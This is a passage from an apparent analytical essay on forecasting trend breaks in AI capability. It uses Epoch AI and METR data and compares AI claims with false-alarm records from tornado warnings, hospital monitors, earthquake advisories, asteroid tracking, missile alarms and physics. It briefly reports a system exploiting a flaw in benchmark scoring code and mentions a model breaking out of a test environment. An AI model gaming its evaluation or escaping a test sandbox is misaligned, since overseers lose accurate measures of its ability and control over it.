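The ECI provides a more suitable count for AI itself. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the record rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026), and no model had scored higher by June. The record rose 22 times over that period, by a median of about 1 point.

Only two steps exceed 3 points. OpenAI's o1-preview gained 5.9 points in September 2024, and o1 gained 6.2 in December. These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same company released them three months apart using the same new technique, so they are nearly one event. Different rules for counting give quite different rates:

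| Rule | Cases | Abrupt changes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of more than 2 points | 22 steps | 5 | 23% |
| Steps of more than 3 points | 22 steps | 2 | 9% |
| The same, merging records set on the same day | 16 steps | 3 | 19% |
| Steps of more than 3 points since January 2025 | 15 steps | 0 | 0% |
| Quarters with a step of more than 3 points | 12 quarters | 2 | 17% |
| The same, treating o1-preview and o1 as one event | 12 quarters | 1 | 8% |

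Merging same-day releases raises the count because of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Neither gained 3 points over the model before it, but together they gained 3.4.

The last two rows are the most useful for a forecaster, because a rate per quarter can serve as a prior for the next quarter. But there is very little data. With one event in the 12 quarters from April 2023 to March 2026, a 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.2% to 38%. The invented prior of 5% was therefore reasonable, but it could reasonably have been 15%.

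Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models, which can change old scores. Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous record by 2.95 points in this table, just below the threshold for a large step. Its score is 153.4 here but 154.0 in another edition, so a small recalculation could add a third large step. Most steps are also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-5.5 Pro's interval runs from 158.4 to 170.3, which includes the scores of two lower-ranked models.

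The largest jump in the index came with the reasoning models, and it fell far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The record rose by 12.7 points between June and December 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the earlier rate of progress at about 8 points a year, which would place the jump roughly 13 months ahead of trend. Measured against the slower climb from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 3.3 points a year, the jump was more than three years ahead.

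### Dated trend breaks

Reasoning models also seem to have sped up capability growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown about 15 points a year since April 2024, 90% faster than before. It also finds a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024. Another Epoch AI analysis puts ECI growth at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

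A one-off jump can make a fitted line look steeper, so measuring growth without the jump helps. From o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the record rose by 18.6 points, or about 14 a year. Growth stayed fast after the jump, which supports a real trend break.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for acceleration by fitting several curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. This is a better test than drawing a line through the latest points, because a more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler one. Three of the four measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale and an index of mathematics benchmarks) showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards.

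The three measures may not be independent, though. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the acceleration in both the ECI and time horizons may come from a common measurement artefact. Benchmark makers choose their questions with current models in mind, and a point on the ECI depends on the assumptions of the statistical model behind it. Even if the acceleration is real, April, September and October 2024 are probably three estimated dates for one change. Counting them as three trend breaks would triple the base rate without adding information.

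METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the period it covers. In its January 2026 data, the doubling time is about seven months for the whole series since 2019, but 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. The enlarged set of tasks contributed to this difference, because it added almost two doublings to the gap between the 2023 version of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Cyber capability has the most unsettled trend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of cyber task, in human time, that models complete 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that its estimate of the doubling time was 8 months in November 2025. By February 2026, AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. It then tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both performed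 well above both trends.

The November estimate implied that task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year, while the February estimate implies 5.9-fold growth. A result that looked abrupt in November could have been ordinary by the February estimate, so anyone who calls a result "far above trend" needs to specify which estimate they are using.

AISI was unsure whether the two new models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. Leaving out any single earlier model moved February's doubling time of 4.7 months only to between 4.1 and 5.0, so that trend didn't depend on one lucky result. But the new models were at the limit of the test, which has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI also calculated a doubling time for METR's 80% time horizons since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened it only from 4.2 months to 4,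 so the model looked close to trend on this indicator despite looking like a break on the other.

Since 2023, there has been one well-supported break in general AI capability and one possible break in the spring of 2026. A prior of about 10% per quarter is a fair summary of that record, though it is not a measurement. With that prior, the report in the earlier example with an artefact rate of 0.1 and a likelihood ratio of 7.5 would raise credence to 45%, compared with 28% from a prior of 5%.

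### Eight striking claims

Nobody seems to keep a register of AI claims and what became of them, so any list has to be picked by hand. These eight claims appeared between November 2024 and February 2026, drew attention among people who follow AI, and were later checked or corrected.

| Claim | Date | What happened | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helped a company's scientists discover 44% more materials | November 2024 | MIT disavowed the paper in May 2025 | Withdrawn |
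| OpenAI's o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | December 2024 | Epoch AI measured about 10% for the released version in April 2025 | Revised |
| Sakana AI's system speeds up programs for AI chips 10 to 100 times | February 2025 | Within days, users found that the system had exploited a flaw in the scoring code | Revised |
| Growth in time horizons may have sped up in 2024 | March 2025 | METR's January 2026 estimates showed faster growth | Held |
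| An OpenAI model performs at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | OpenAI published the proofs, and Google DeepMind reached the same score under official grading | Held |
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | October 2025 | The OpenAI executive who made the claim deleted it within days | Withdrawn |
| AI proved Erdős problem 728 | January 2026 | Software verified the proof, and mathematicians found no earlier solution | Held |
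| Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 14.5 hours | February 2026 | METR corrected a fitting error in March and lowered it to 12 hours | Revised |

The October claim was a reporting error. Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems in question. That was useful literature searching, but it wasn't evidence that a model could do original mathematics.

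Three months after this episode, AI did solve an Erdős problem, Problem 728. That claim was more convincing than the withdrawn one because a computer had verified every step of the proof and people now knew to search the literature first. The withdrawal in October should have returned readers' confidence that AI could solve such problems roughly to where it was before the claim, and no lower.

The materials paper took much longer to be discredited. A doctoral student at MIT reported that scientists at a large company discovered more materials and filed more patents after getting an AI tool, and prominent economists praised the work. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data. Because the paper did not name the company and outsiders could not examine the data, the fact that it had gone six months without being withdrawn was weak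 evidence that it was sound.

People doubted OpenAI's Olympiad claim because the company had arranged its own grading outside the official process. Those doubts were reasonable at the time, but anyone could read the proofs, and a second company's officially graded result made it much more plausible that a language model had reached that level.

Revised claims are often still partly informative. The o3 scores came from different versions of the model, with different amounts of computing power and somewhat different sets of problems, and even 10% was well above what earlier models had managed on FrontierMath. Some revisions make progress look faster, as AISI's new doubling time did.

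### From a list to an artefact rate

Three of the eight claims (the materials paper, Sakana's speed-ups and the October Erdős claim), or 38%, were mainly artefacts. The eight are not a random sample, and even if they were, the 95% interval would run from 9% to 76%. Public failures are easier to remember than claims that proved correct, which raises the share, while undiscovered errors lower it.

The artefact rate in the earlier formula, e, is the probability that a false report appears when there is no true reading. Even a perfect list of claims would not give e, because it would show only the share of reports that are false, and that share also depends on how often true readings occur. To find e, someone would also have to count the occasions when a false report could have appeared and didn't.

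In the earlier example, a change produces a true reading 80% of the time and chance produces one 1% of the time. If 38% really is the share of reports that are artefacts, e would be about 0.03 at a base rate of 5% and about 0.01 at a base rate of 1%. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio, 1/e, would be 32 in the first case and 91 in the second.

The list is more informative about timing. Of the five claims that did not hold as first stated, three were corrected or deleted within two months. The o3 score took four months and the materials paper took six. This roughly fits the earlier assumption that publishers withdraw 60% of misleading signals within two months, but five cases are too few to test it well. The quick corrections came where outsiders could inspect the evidence or the publisher kept checking its own work.

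A proper estimate would require someone to record every claim that meets a fixed standard on the day it appears, before anyone knows whether it will hold up, and then check all of them after six months. The record should separate company announcements, academic papers and independent tests. Correcting METR's fitting error lowered a number by a sixth, while deleting a social media post removed the whole claim, though both are failures of a kind.

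### If AI speeds up its own development

All of these rates come from periods when people did most of the research. Sempere used his tally to estimate a 30% chance that AI would have a large and robust discontinuity, at about 2% a year if it ever does. He admitted that he had not reached these numbers in a principled way, and added that one might argue such probabilities apply only while humans are doing the research.

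If AI systems do a growing share of AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and the growth rate would rise with capability. According to Globaia, METR judged in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. If growth accelerates in this way, a forecaster who extends an exponential trend would record one break after another. A forecaster who fits a hyperbolic curve might record none, as with the Royal Navy's ships, even though events would move just as fast.

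The past could also mislead in the other direction. Research needs computing power and time for experiments, and more AI labour does not automatically supply either. A commenter on Sempere's post calculated that, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million, even a secret project costing about $1 trillion would put AI less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power at the time.

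A forecaster who is unsure whether the old rate still applies can take a weighted average of the possible rates. Suppose there is a 70% chance that breaks still come in 8% of quarters and a 30% chance that they now come in 25%. The prior probability of a break next quarter is then 0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 13%. The 25% is a guess, since no past period shows how often trends break when AI does much of the research.

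## False-alarm records in other monitored systems

Eight hand-picked claims are too few to show how often warnings about AI fail. Other fields have run alarms for decades, and some have recorded whether each one was right. We can compare these systems by how often their alarms are false, how quickly someone corrects a false one, what other evidence can confirm an alarm, and how many real events there have been to check the system against. If there have been few real events, we can only guess how often the alarms are false.

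### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service has records of its tornado warnings going back to 1986. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) reviewed its recent performance for the Commerce Department's inspector general in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. The Service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, which gives it plenty of events to score its warnings against. It aims for no more than 71% of its warnings to be false alarms, for a warning to be in force for at least 72% of the average tornado's duration, and for an average lead time of at least 13 minutes. Since 2011 it has met the false-alarm target in nine of 12 years but has consistently missed the other two targets.

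Each tornado warning expires, usually within an hour, so a false one doesn't last long. Staff then survey any damage to verify reports of a tornado. The Service scores all its warnings, including those that no tornado followed, so its record avoids the bias of studies that look only at ecosystems that collapsed.

Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, recalculated warning performance for 1986 to 2016 using the same definitions for every year. The share of tornadoes warned of before they formed rose from about a quarter to two-thirds, then fell to about half in 2013–16. For those tornadoes, the average lead time stayed near 18.8 minutes until 2011 and then dropped to 15.6. In May 2011 a tornado killed about 160 people in Joplin, Missouri, and calls for fewer false alarms followed. Brooks and Correia conclude that forecasters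 began to require more evidence before issuing a warning. Tornadoes had not become harder to forecast. Forecasters also shortened the typical duration of a warning from 45 minutes to 30.

Brooks and Correia use signal detection theory to explain the trade-off between missed tornadoes and false alarms. In their model, forecasters combine all their evidence about a storm into one number, which tends to be higher for storms that produce tornadoes, and issue a warning when it passes a threshold. The numbers for storms with and without tornadoes form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures the forecasters' skill. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only more skill can reduce both at once.

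For 2008–11, Brooks and Correia put the distance between about 1 and 1.35. They assume that one in ten of the situations in which forecasters consider a warning produces a tornado. With a distance of 1.2, their model gives the following results for two thresholds:

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes with a warning in advance | 66% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 12% |
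| False alarm ratio | 75% | 68% |
| Likelihood ratio of a warning | 3.1 | 4.3 |

Reducing the false alarm ratio by seven points lowers the detection rate by 15 points. This is close to what happened after 2011, and Brooks and Correia derive a similar tradeoff of about two points of detection lost for each point cut from the false alarm ratio.

A likelihood ratio of 3 or 4 seems low for a service with national radar coverage because it compares tornado-producing storms with other threatening storms, not with quiet days. The prior is already 10% when forecasters start to consider a warning. The averages also combine tornadoes of different strengths. Since 2000, forecasters have warned in advance of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the 0-to-5 damage scale, compared with 60 to 70% of the weakest ones. Most of the decline after 2011 was among weak tornadoes.

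Even this long record contains a measurement error. Bewley and colleagues found that since 2008 the Service has defined lead time in its publications as the time between the warning and the start of the tornado, but has calculated it by splitting each tornado into one-minute segments and averaging the segments' lead times. In December 2022, forecasters in Texas issued a warning seven minutes after a 16-minute tornado had touched down. The lead time was zero by the published definition, but the official figure was 2.65 minutes. Across all tornadoes, the official method raised the average lead time by 12%.

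### Hospital heart monitors

Intensive care monitors sound far more alarms than anyone could investigate. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm for 461 patients at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days, a total of 2,558,760. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. A patient brushing their teeth can trigger a false alarm.

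The share of alarms that are true varies widely by alarm type. According to *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise*, it ranged in the San Francisco data from 3.3% for an abnormally slow heart rhythm to 68.7% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. A nurse who applied the overall figure to every alarm would trust slow-rhythm alarms too much and ventricular fibrillation alarms far too little.

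A true alarm may also require no action. Drew and colleagues found 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, but 93% of these episodes were too short to need treatment.

The nurse scientists judged the alarms by independent confirmation, checking them against evidence that the suspected fault could not have affected. If the heart has stopped, the pressure in the arteries should fall almost to zero at the same moment, so a normal pressure reading from a separate sensor shows that an alarm for a stopped heart is false. So does a regular pulse from a good-quality oxygen sensor, or a heartbeat visible in any of the seven electrical recordings.

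A computer can do some of this automatically. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* describes an algorithm that compared critical heart alarms with arterial pressure and suppressed 59.7% of the false ones. It suppressed no true alarms except those for ventricular tachycardia, of which it suppressed 9.4%. If such a filter worked equally well on the San Francisco alarms and suppressed no true ones, the share of true alarms would rise from 11% to 24%. A second reading helps less when the same disturbance affects both sensors. If patients' movements usually did this, so that the filter suppressed only 10% of the false alarms, the share would rise only to 12%.

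### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 the health software company Epic Systems released a model that predicts sepsis from patients' records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers then found that it performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a study of admitted patients in which the model caught 33% of cases and only 12% of its alarms were true. One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so it may have flagged some patients only after their doctors suspected an infection.

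Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, including 7,401 with sepsis. They set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. The second version typically gave two to ten hours' notice. It did almost as well when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests.

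The results show how much the base rate affects an alarm's record. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, an alarm had a likelihood ratio of about 15, three times the figure at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet only 20% of MetroHealth's flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Oregon patients. The same score also meant different things at different hospitals. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta.

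Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one alarm. The model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient dozens of times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that 14.5% of alarms were true if each hospital stay counts once. If each prediction counts separately, the figure for the same model and patients is about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

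A false-alarm record can also become outdated when conditions change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the first version of the sepsis model in April 2020, within a month of admitting its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses complained that there were too many. The new disease may have made the model less accurate, since its developers had built it with data from other kinds of patients. But there were also more very sick patients, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

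### Japan's megaquake advisory

Some alarms warn of events so rare that nobody can score the alarms this way. On 8 August 2024 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck off Miyazaki in southwestern Japan, at the edge of the Nankai Trough, a fault zone along the Pacific coast. The Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first advisory that a much larger earthquake had become more likely. A magnitude 9.1 earthquake there could kill hundreds of thousands of people.

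The rules for the alarm existed before the earthquake. *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024* (2024) explains that an earthquake of magnitude at least 7 but below 8 in the expected source region leads to an advisory, the lower of two alert levels. According to Osaka City's *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, the agency first announces that it is investigating, then experts assess the data, and then the agency chooses an alert level.

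The official advisory panel said that a magnitude 7 earthquake is followed by a bigger one about once in a few hundred cases, Komiya reported for Reuters. The advisory lasted a week, so the risk should be compared with that of an ordinary week. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough* gives a 70 to 80% chance of a magnitude 8 or 9 earthquake within 30 years. If that risk is constant, it comes to about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,300 per week. A risk of 1 in 300 is about four times that, but still leaves a 99.7% chance that no bigger earthquake would follow.

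A first earthquake of magnitude 8 would be a much stronger signal, but nobody knows how much stronger. The Japan Times (2023) reported a study that put the chance of a second one within a week at between 2.1% and 77%, or 100 to 3,600 times normal. The researchers attributed this wide range to the shortage of historical examples. Dividing 2.1% by 100 gives the study's normal risk, about 1 in 4,700 per week or one earthquake every 90 years, which is lower than the official figure. A statement that the risk is some number of times higher than usual can therefore mislead unless it includes the usual risk.

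CGTN (2024) reported that by 14 August, the second-to-last day of the advisory, the agency had seen no significant movement in the crust. No megaquake followed that week. That does not make the advisory wrong, since it never said that a megaquake was likely, but nobody can claim that it was well calibrated either. If the true risk after such an earthquake is 1 in 300, Japan would need to issue about 900 advisories to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one followed by a megaquake.

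Such warnings sometimes come true. On 9 March 2011, a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck off northeastern Japan, and the magnitude 9.0 Tōhoku earthquake followed two days later. If a forecaster had put the chance of the second earthquake at 1 in 300, that estimate could still have been correct, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

### The asteroid whose risk rose before it vanished

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to cause severe local damage, and had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives estimates that rose from 2.3% to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of at least that size. The estimate fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% a day later and finally 0.004%.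 The European Space Agency's estimate peaked at 2.8%, and the agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) put the risk at 0.001% by 25 February.

Neither agency had made a mistake. Astronomers can't measure an orbit exactly, so they calculate the region where the asteroid could be on the date of the possible impact. The probability of impact is roughly the share of that region that Earth takes up. While the risk was still rising, ESA (2025) explained that new observations shrink the region, so Earth fills more of it as long as it remains inside. If later observations put Earth outside the region, the probability quickly drops to zero.

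A simplified calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the asteroid's position along a line follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and Earth is a target of width w at a distance d from the most likely position. When w is small compared with σ:

P(impact) ≈ [w / (σ√(2π))] × exp(−d²/2σ²)

The first part grows as σ shrinks, because the same total probability is concentrated in a smaller space. The exponential part falls, slowly at first and then very fast, because Earth moves from the middle of the curve into its tail. Probability peaks when σ equals d. With an invented distance of 100,000 km and a target 13,000 km wide:

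| Uncertainty σ | Probability of impact |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 km | 0.5% |
| 400,000 km | 1.3% |
| 200,000 km | 2.3% |
| 100,000 km | 3.1% |
| 50,000 km | 1.4% |
| 25,000 km | 0.01% |

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was always going to miss Earth in 2032. In CBS News' *Odds of asteroid YR4 2024 hitting Earth in 2032 go up*, ESA's Richard Moissl explained that the probability of an impact went up "even though nothing has truly changed".

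This doesn't contradict the rule that a rational person can't expect their probability estimate to move in a particular direction, because the table assumes a miss, and the astronomers didn't know there would be one. Suppose the probability of impact is 1% and new observations will cut the region to a third of its size. There is a one-in-three chance that Earth will still be inside, which would triple the probability to 3%, and a two-in-three chance that the probability will drop to zero. A rise to 3% is therefore evidence of greater danger.

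Confirmation depended on when astronomers could make more observations. For about a week around the full moon, the sky was too bright to see the asteroid well, so a stable risk estimate during that week did not mean the risk had survived a check. The agreement between NASA and ESA was also weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both relied on observations from a shared clearing house, the Minor Planet Center. The two agencies could catch each other's calculation errors, but not an error in the shared data.

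The same asteroid then caused a second false alarm, about the Moon, and this one took most of a year to correct. The chance of a lunar impact rose from 0.8% to about 4% before the asteroid faded from view in spring 2025. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that astronomers found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might see it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* reports that the new images cut the uncertainty by a factor of more than 30 and put the asteroid about 22,900 km from the Moon's centre.

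### Missile alarms

Some false alarms nearly caused disasters because the people in charge had only minutes to check them. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers then checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles. They found no launches, and the alarm ended after about six minutes.

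On 3 June 1980, displays at US command centres showed two incoming missiles, then 200, then other numbers. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip was putting random digits into messages that should have reported zero missiles. The displays at different command centres disagreed, which suggested an error, and the sensors again showed no missiles. The fault recurred three days later. In both years the check worked because the error was in the computers that processed and passed on the warning, and officers could check the original sensor data without them.

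The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to check because the error was in the data. A new satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust. Ground radar was the independent check, but it couldn't detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, several minutes later. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles and that he didn't fully trust the new system. In terms of Bayes' rule, he judged that this signal was improbable even if an attack was coming, and that a false signal from the new system was fairly likely.

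On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the islands, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The recorded drill message had included the words "this is not a drill", and the employee could send the alert without a colleague's approval. The US military confirmed within minutes that there was no missile. But the agency had no prepared message for withdrawing an alert, and the correction didn't reach phones until 38 minutes after the alarm. Officials had posted a correction on social media earlier, but many people in shelters would not have seen it.

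NORAD's full record was far worse than these incidents suggest. A US Senate report in 1980 counted about 150 alarms over 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as possible attacks. All of them were false, so the false alarm ratio was 100%. We can infer almost nothing from that ratio about how the system would perform in a real attack, because there were no attacks from which to calculate a detection rate.

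### Physics results that disappeared

Physicists usually require a result to reach "five sigma" before they claim a discovery. This means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme only about once in 3.5 million tries. Some false results still pass this test easily, because it doesn't account for faulty equipment or mistakes in interpretation.

In September 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, had travelled 730 km from the CERN laboratory near Geneva to Gran Sasso in Italy about 60 nanoseconds faster than light would have. The stated significance was about six sigma, meaning that random variation alone would produce such a result about one time in a billion. The team knew how implausible the result was and asked other physicists to look for errors. In November it repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of neutrinos and got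 the same answer. This ruled out one suspected error, but the team had used the same timing equipment. In February 2012 it disclosed that a fibre-optic cable had been loose and a clock had been slightly off. In March the team running ICARUS, a separate detector at Gran Sasso, found that neutrinos arrived when light would.

OPERA shows how the possibility of an artefact limits a likelihood ratio. More neutrinos could have raised the significance from six sigma to ten without making a loose cable any less likely. Neutrinos from a supernova seen in 1987 were already evidence against the result. They arrived only hours before the supernova's light, but would have arrived about four years before it if they had exceeded the speed of light by the same proportion. Those neutrinos had much lower energies, so they didn't refute OPERA, but they were a good reason for a low prior.

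In March 2014, the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected a pattern in the oldest light in the universe at well above five sigma, and interpreted it as a trace of gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. The pattern was real, but dust in our galaxy can also produce it. BICEP2 observed at a single frequency, so it couldn't separate the two sources well. The Planck satellite observed at several frequencies, including some where dust is much brighter. In early 2015, a joint analysis by the two teams found that dust could explain most of the signal and that no significant evidence for the gravitational waves remained.

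The third result was probably just chance. In December 2015 two experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, both saw slightly more pairs of photons than expected at an energy of 750 gigaelectronvolts, a possible sign of a new particle. At that energy alone, the ATLAS excess was 3.6 sigma, which had about a 1 in 6,000 probability of arising by chance. But the researchers had searched a wide range of energies, and the probability of chance producing such a significant excess somewhere in that range was about 1 in 44, or two sigma. Watching 20 indicators and reporting the most striking creates the same problem. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about the possible particle. When both experiments presented much more data in August 2016, the excess had disappeared.

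These three results stood for five to ten months because the checks that mattered needed a second experiment or a year's new data, so lasting the first two months was weak evidence that they were correct.

### True warnings that people discounted

False alarms can also cause harm by making people miss a true one. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in a prominent hospital in 2010. The monitor had sounded several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The alarms were correct, and staff could have confirmed them by going to the bedside.

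Intelligence agencies can make the same mistake more deliberately. In spring 1973, after warnings that Egypt was preparing to attack, Israel put its forces on alert and called up some reservists at considerable cost. No attack came, and this strengthened the position of analysts who had thought war unlikely. When Egypt and Syria massed troops again that autumn, Israeli military intelligence still rated war as unlikely and interpreted the Egyptian preparations as an exercise. The two countries attacked on 6 October.

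The spring alarm was a reason to trust similar warnings somewhat less, but not to dismiss them. The analysts needed evidence that an exercise would not produce. Some became available when Soviet advisers' families began to leave Egypt and Syria shortly before the attack.

### What carries over to AI

The table compares the systems. The last two rows contain only well-known false alarms, so their failure rates don't describe missile warnings or physics in general.

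| System | False alarms | Time to correction | What confirms or refutes an alarm | True events for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US tornado warnings | About 70–75% of warnings | Usually within an hour | Damage surveys | About 1,400 tornadoes a year |
| Heart-rhythm alarms | 89% of those checked | Minutes, if someone looks | Blood pressure, pulse | About 1,400 true alarms in one month |
| Epic sepsis model, second version | 74–87% of flagged visits | Hours to days | Laboratory tests and later illness | 7,401 cases |
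| Nankai Trough advisory | No megaquake after the first advisory | One week | Monitoring of the crust | None under the advisory system |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Ruled out after a 3.1% peak | About a week from the peak | New telescope observations | No impact by a tracked asteroid this large |
| Missile alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 2018 | All false | Minutes, or 38 minutes in Hawaii | Separate satellites and radars | None |
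| OPERA, BICEP2, 750 GeV | All failed | 5–10 months | A second experiment or more data | Not applicable to selected failures |

The first three rows have surprisingly similar false alarm ratios, but there is no reason to assume that 70 to 90% of AI warnings are also false, since AI warnings have different thresholds and base rates.

Independent confirmation is much easier to apply to AI. Rerunning a surprising model on the same benchmark is like OPERA's second measurement, while another organisation's test with new private questions is closer to ICARUS. The check also has to test the claim itself. BICEP2's pattern was real but did not establish the claim based on it. Similarly, a second benchmark can confirm that a model is better at software tasks without showing that AI research is about to accelerate.

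Scoring AI warnings will be much harder. Estimating a false alarm ratio of about 75% to within ten percentage points requires around 72 independent alarms. The eight claims in the earlier list appeared over 15 months, so collecting 72 at that rate would take about 11 years. A wider search would find more claims, but many would concern the same few models and benchmarks. The events that matter most, such as an abrupt rise in catastrophic risk, may never happen often enough for anyone to score warnings about them.

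The instruments would also change during those 11 years. Brooks and Correia could compare 31 years of tornado warnings because they had the start and end times of each warning and tornado and could apply one definition throughout. AI benchmarks last a year or two before the best models solve nearly every task in them. METR reran old models when it changed its tasks, which is the right approach but works only while those models remain available. The COVID-19 episode in Michigan also suggests that an alarm's record can become unreliable just when conditions change most.

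AI estimates can't be expected to become more precise over time as estimates of asteroid orbits do. More observations of asteroid 2024 YR4 measured the same orbit more precisely, whereas AI evaluators keep measuring new models. METR's uncertainty intervals have widened as models reached the limit of its tasks. A rising estimate from an AI test also has no standard explanation like the shrinking region of an asteroid's possible positions, so each rise needs its own explanation.

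Many people who report AI results have a stake in them. An AI company sells the model it evaluates, and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. Astronomers, by contrast, gain little from overstating an impact risk when anyone with the data can recalculate it. The first Epic model reached hundreds of hospitals before outside studies revealed its weaknesses. Even a public agency with no product to sell published flattering lead times for more than a decade, until outside evaluators checked the calculation against the definition.

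A reporter with a stake in a claim can still be right, and how much the stake matters depends on the claim. A company that announces a record score would probably have publicised a lucky or inflated one too, so its announcement is weaker evidence than the same score from an outside tester. A company has less to gain from exaggerating when it discloses that its model broke out of a test environment, although such a disclosure can also advertise the model's power.

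## Statistical methods for combining weak signals

Most AI warnings are weak evidence on their own, but several can add up to strong evidence, as long as one mistake couldn't have produced them all.

### Independent signals

Signals are independent, in the sense that matters here, when their errors are unrelated. Independent signals can still agree most of the time, as two good thermometers do, because they respond to the same thing. Their likelihood ratios multiply:

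posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Suppose five signals each have a likelihood ratio of 3. One of them raises a 5% prior to only 14%. All five together multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and raise the same prior to 93%.

The product of likelihood ratios should also include ordinary readings. A reading that is three times as probable without a change as with one has a ratio of 1/3, so it cancels an alarm with a ratio of 3. Five such alarms and four such readings have a combined ratio of 3. Someone who multiplies only the ratios of the alarms that made the news will usually get a number far too high.

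If a publisher withdraws one of the five signals and reveals nothing else, the forecaster divides the product of the five ratios by that signal's ratio. The product falls from 243 to 81, and the probability from 93% to 81%. Forecasters who wrote down each ratio at the time can do this easily, but it is nearly impossible from the final probability alone.

### The discount for correlation

Suppose instead that the errors of n signals are normally distributed with the same variance, and that any two of them have a correlation of r. As with families of similar test questions, the correlation multiplies the variance of their average by 1 + (n − 1)r. The n correlated signals are therefore worth only

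n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

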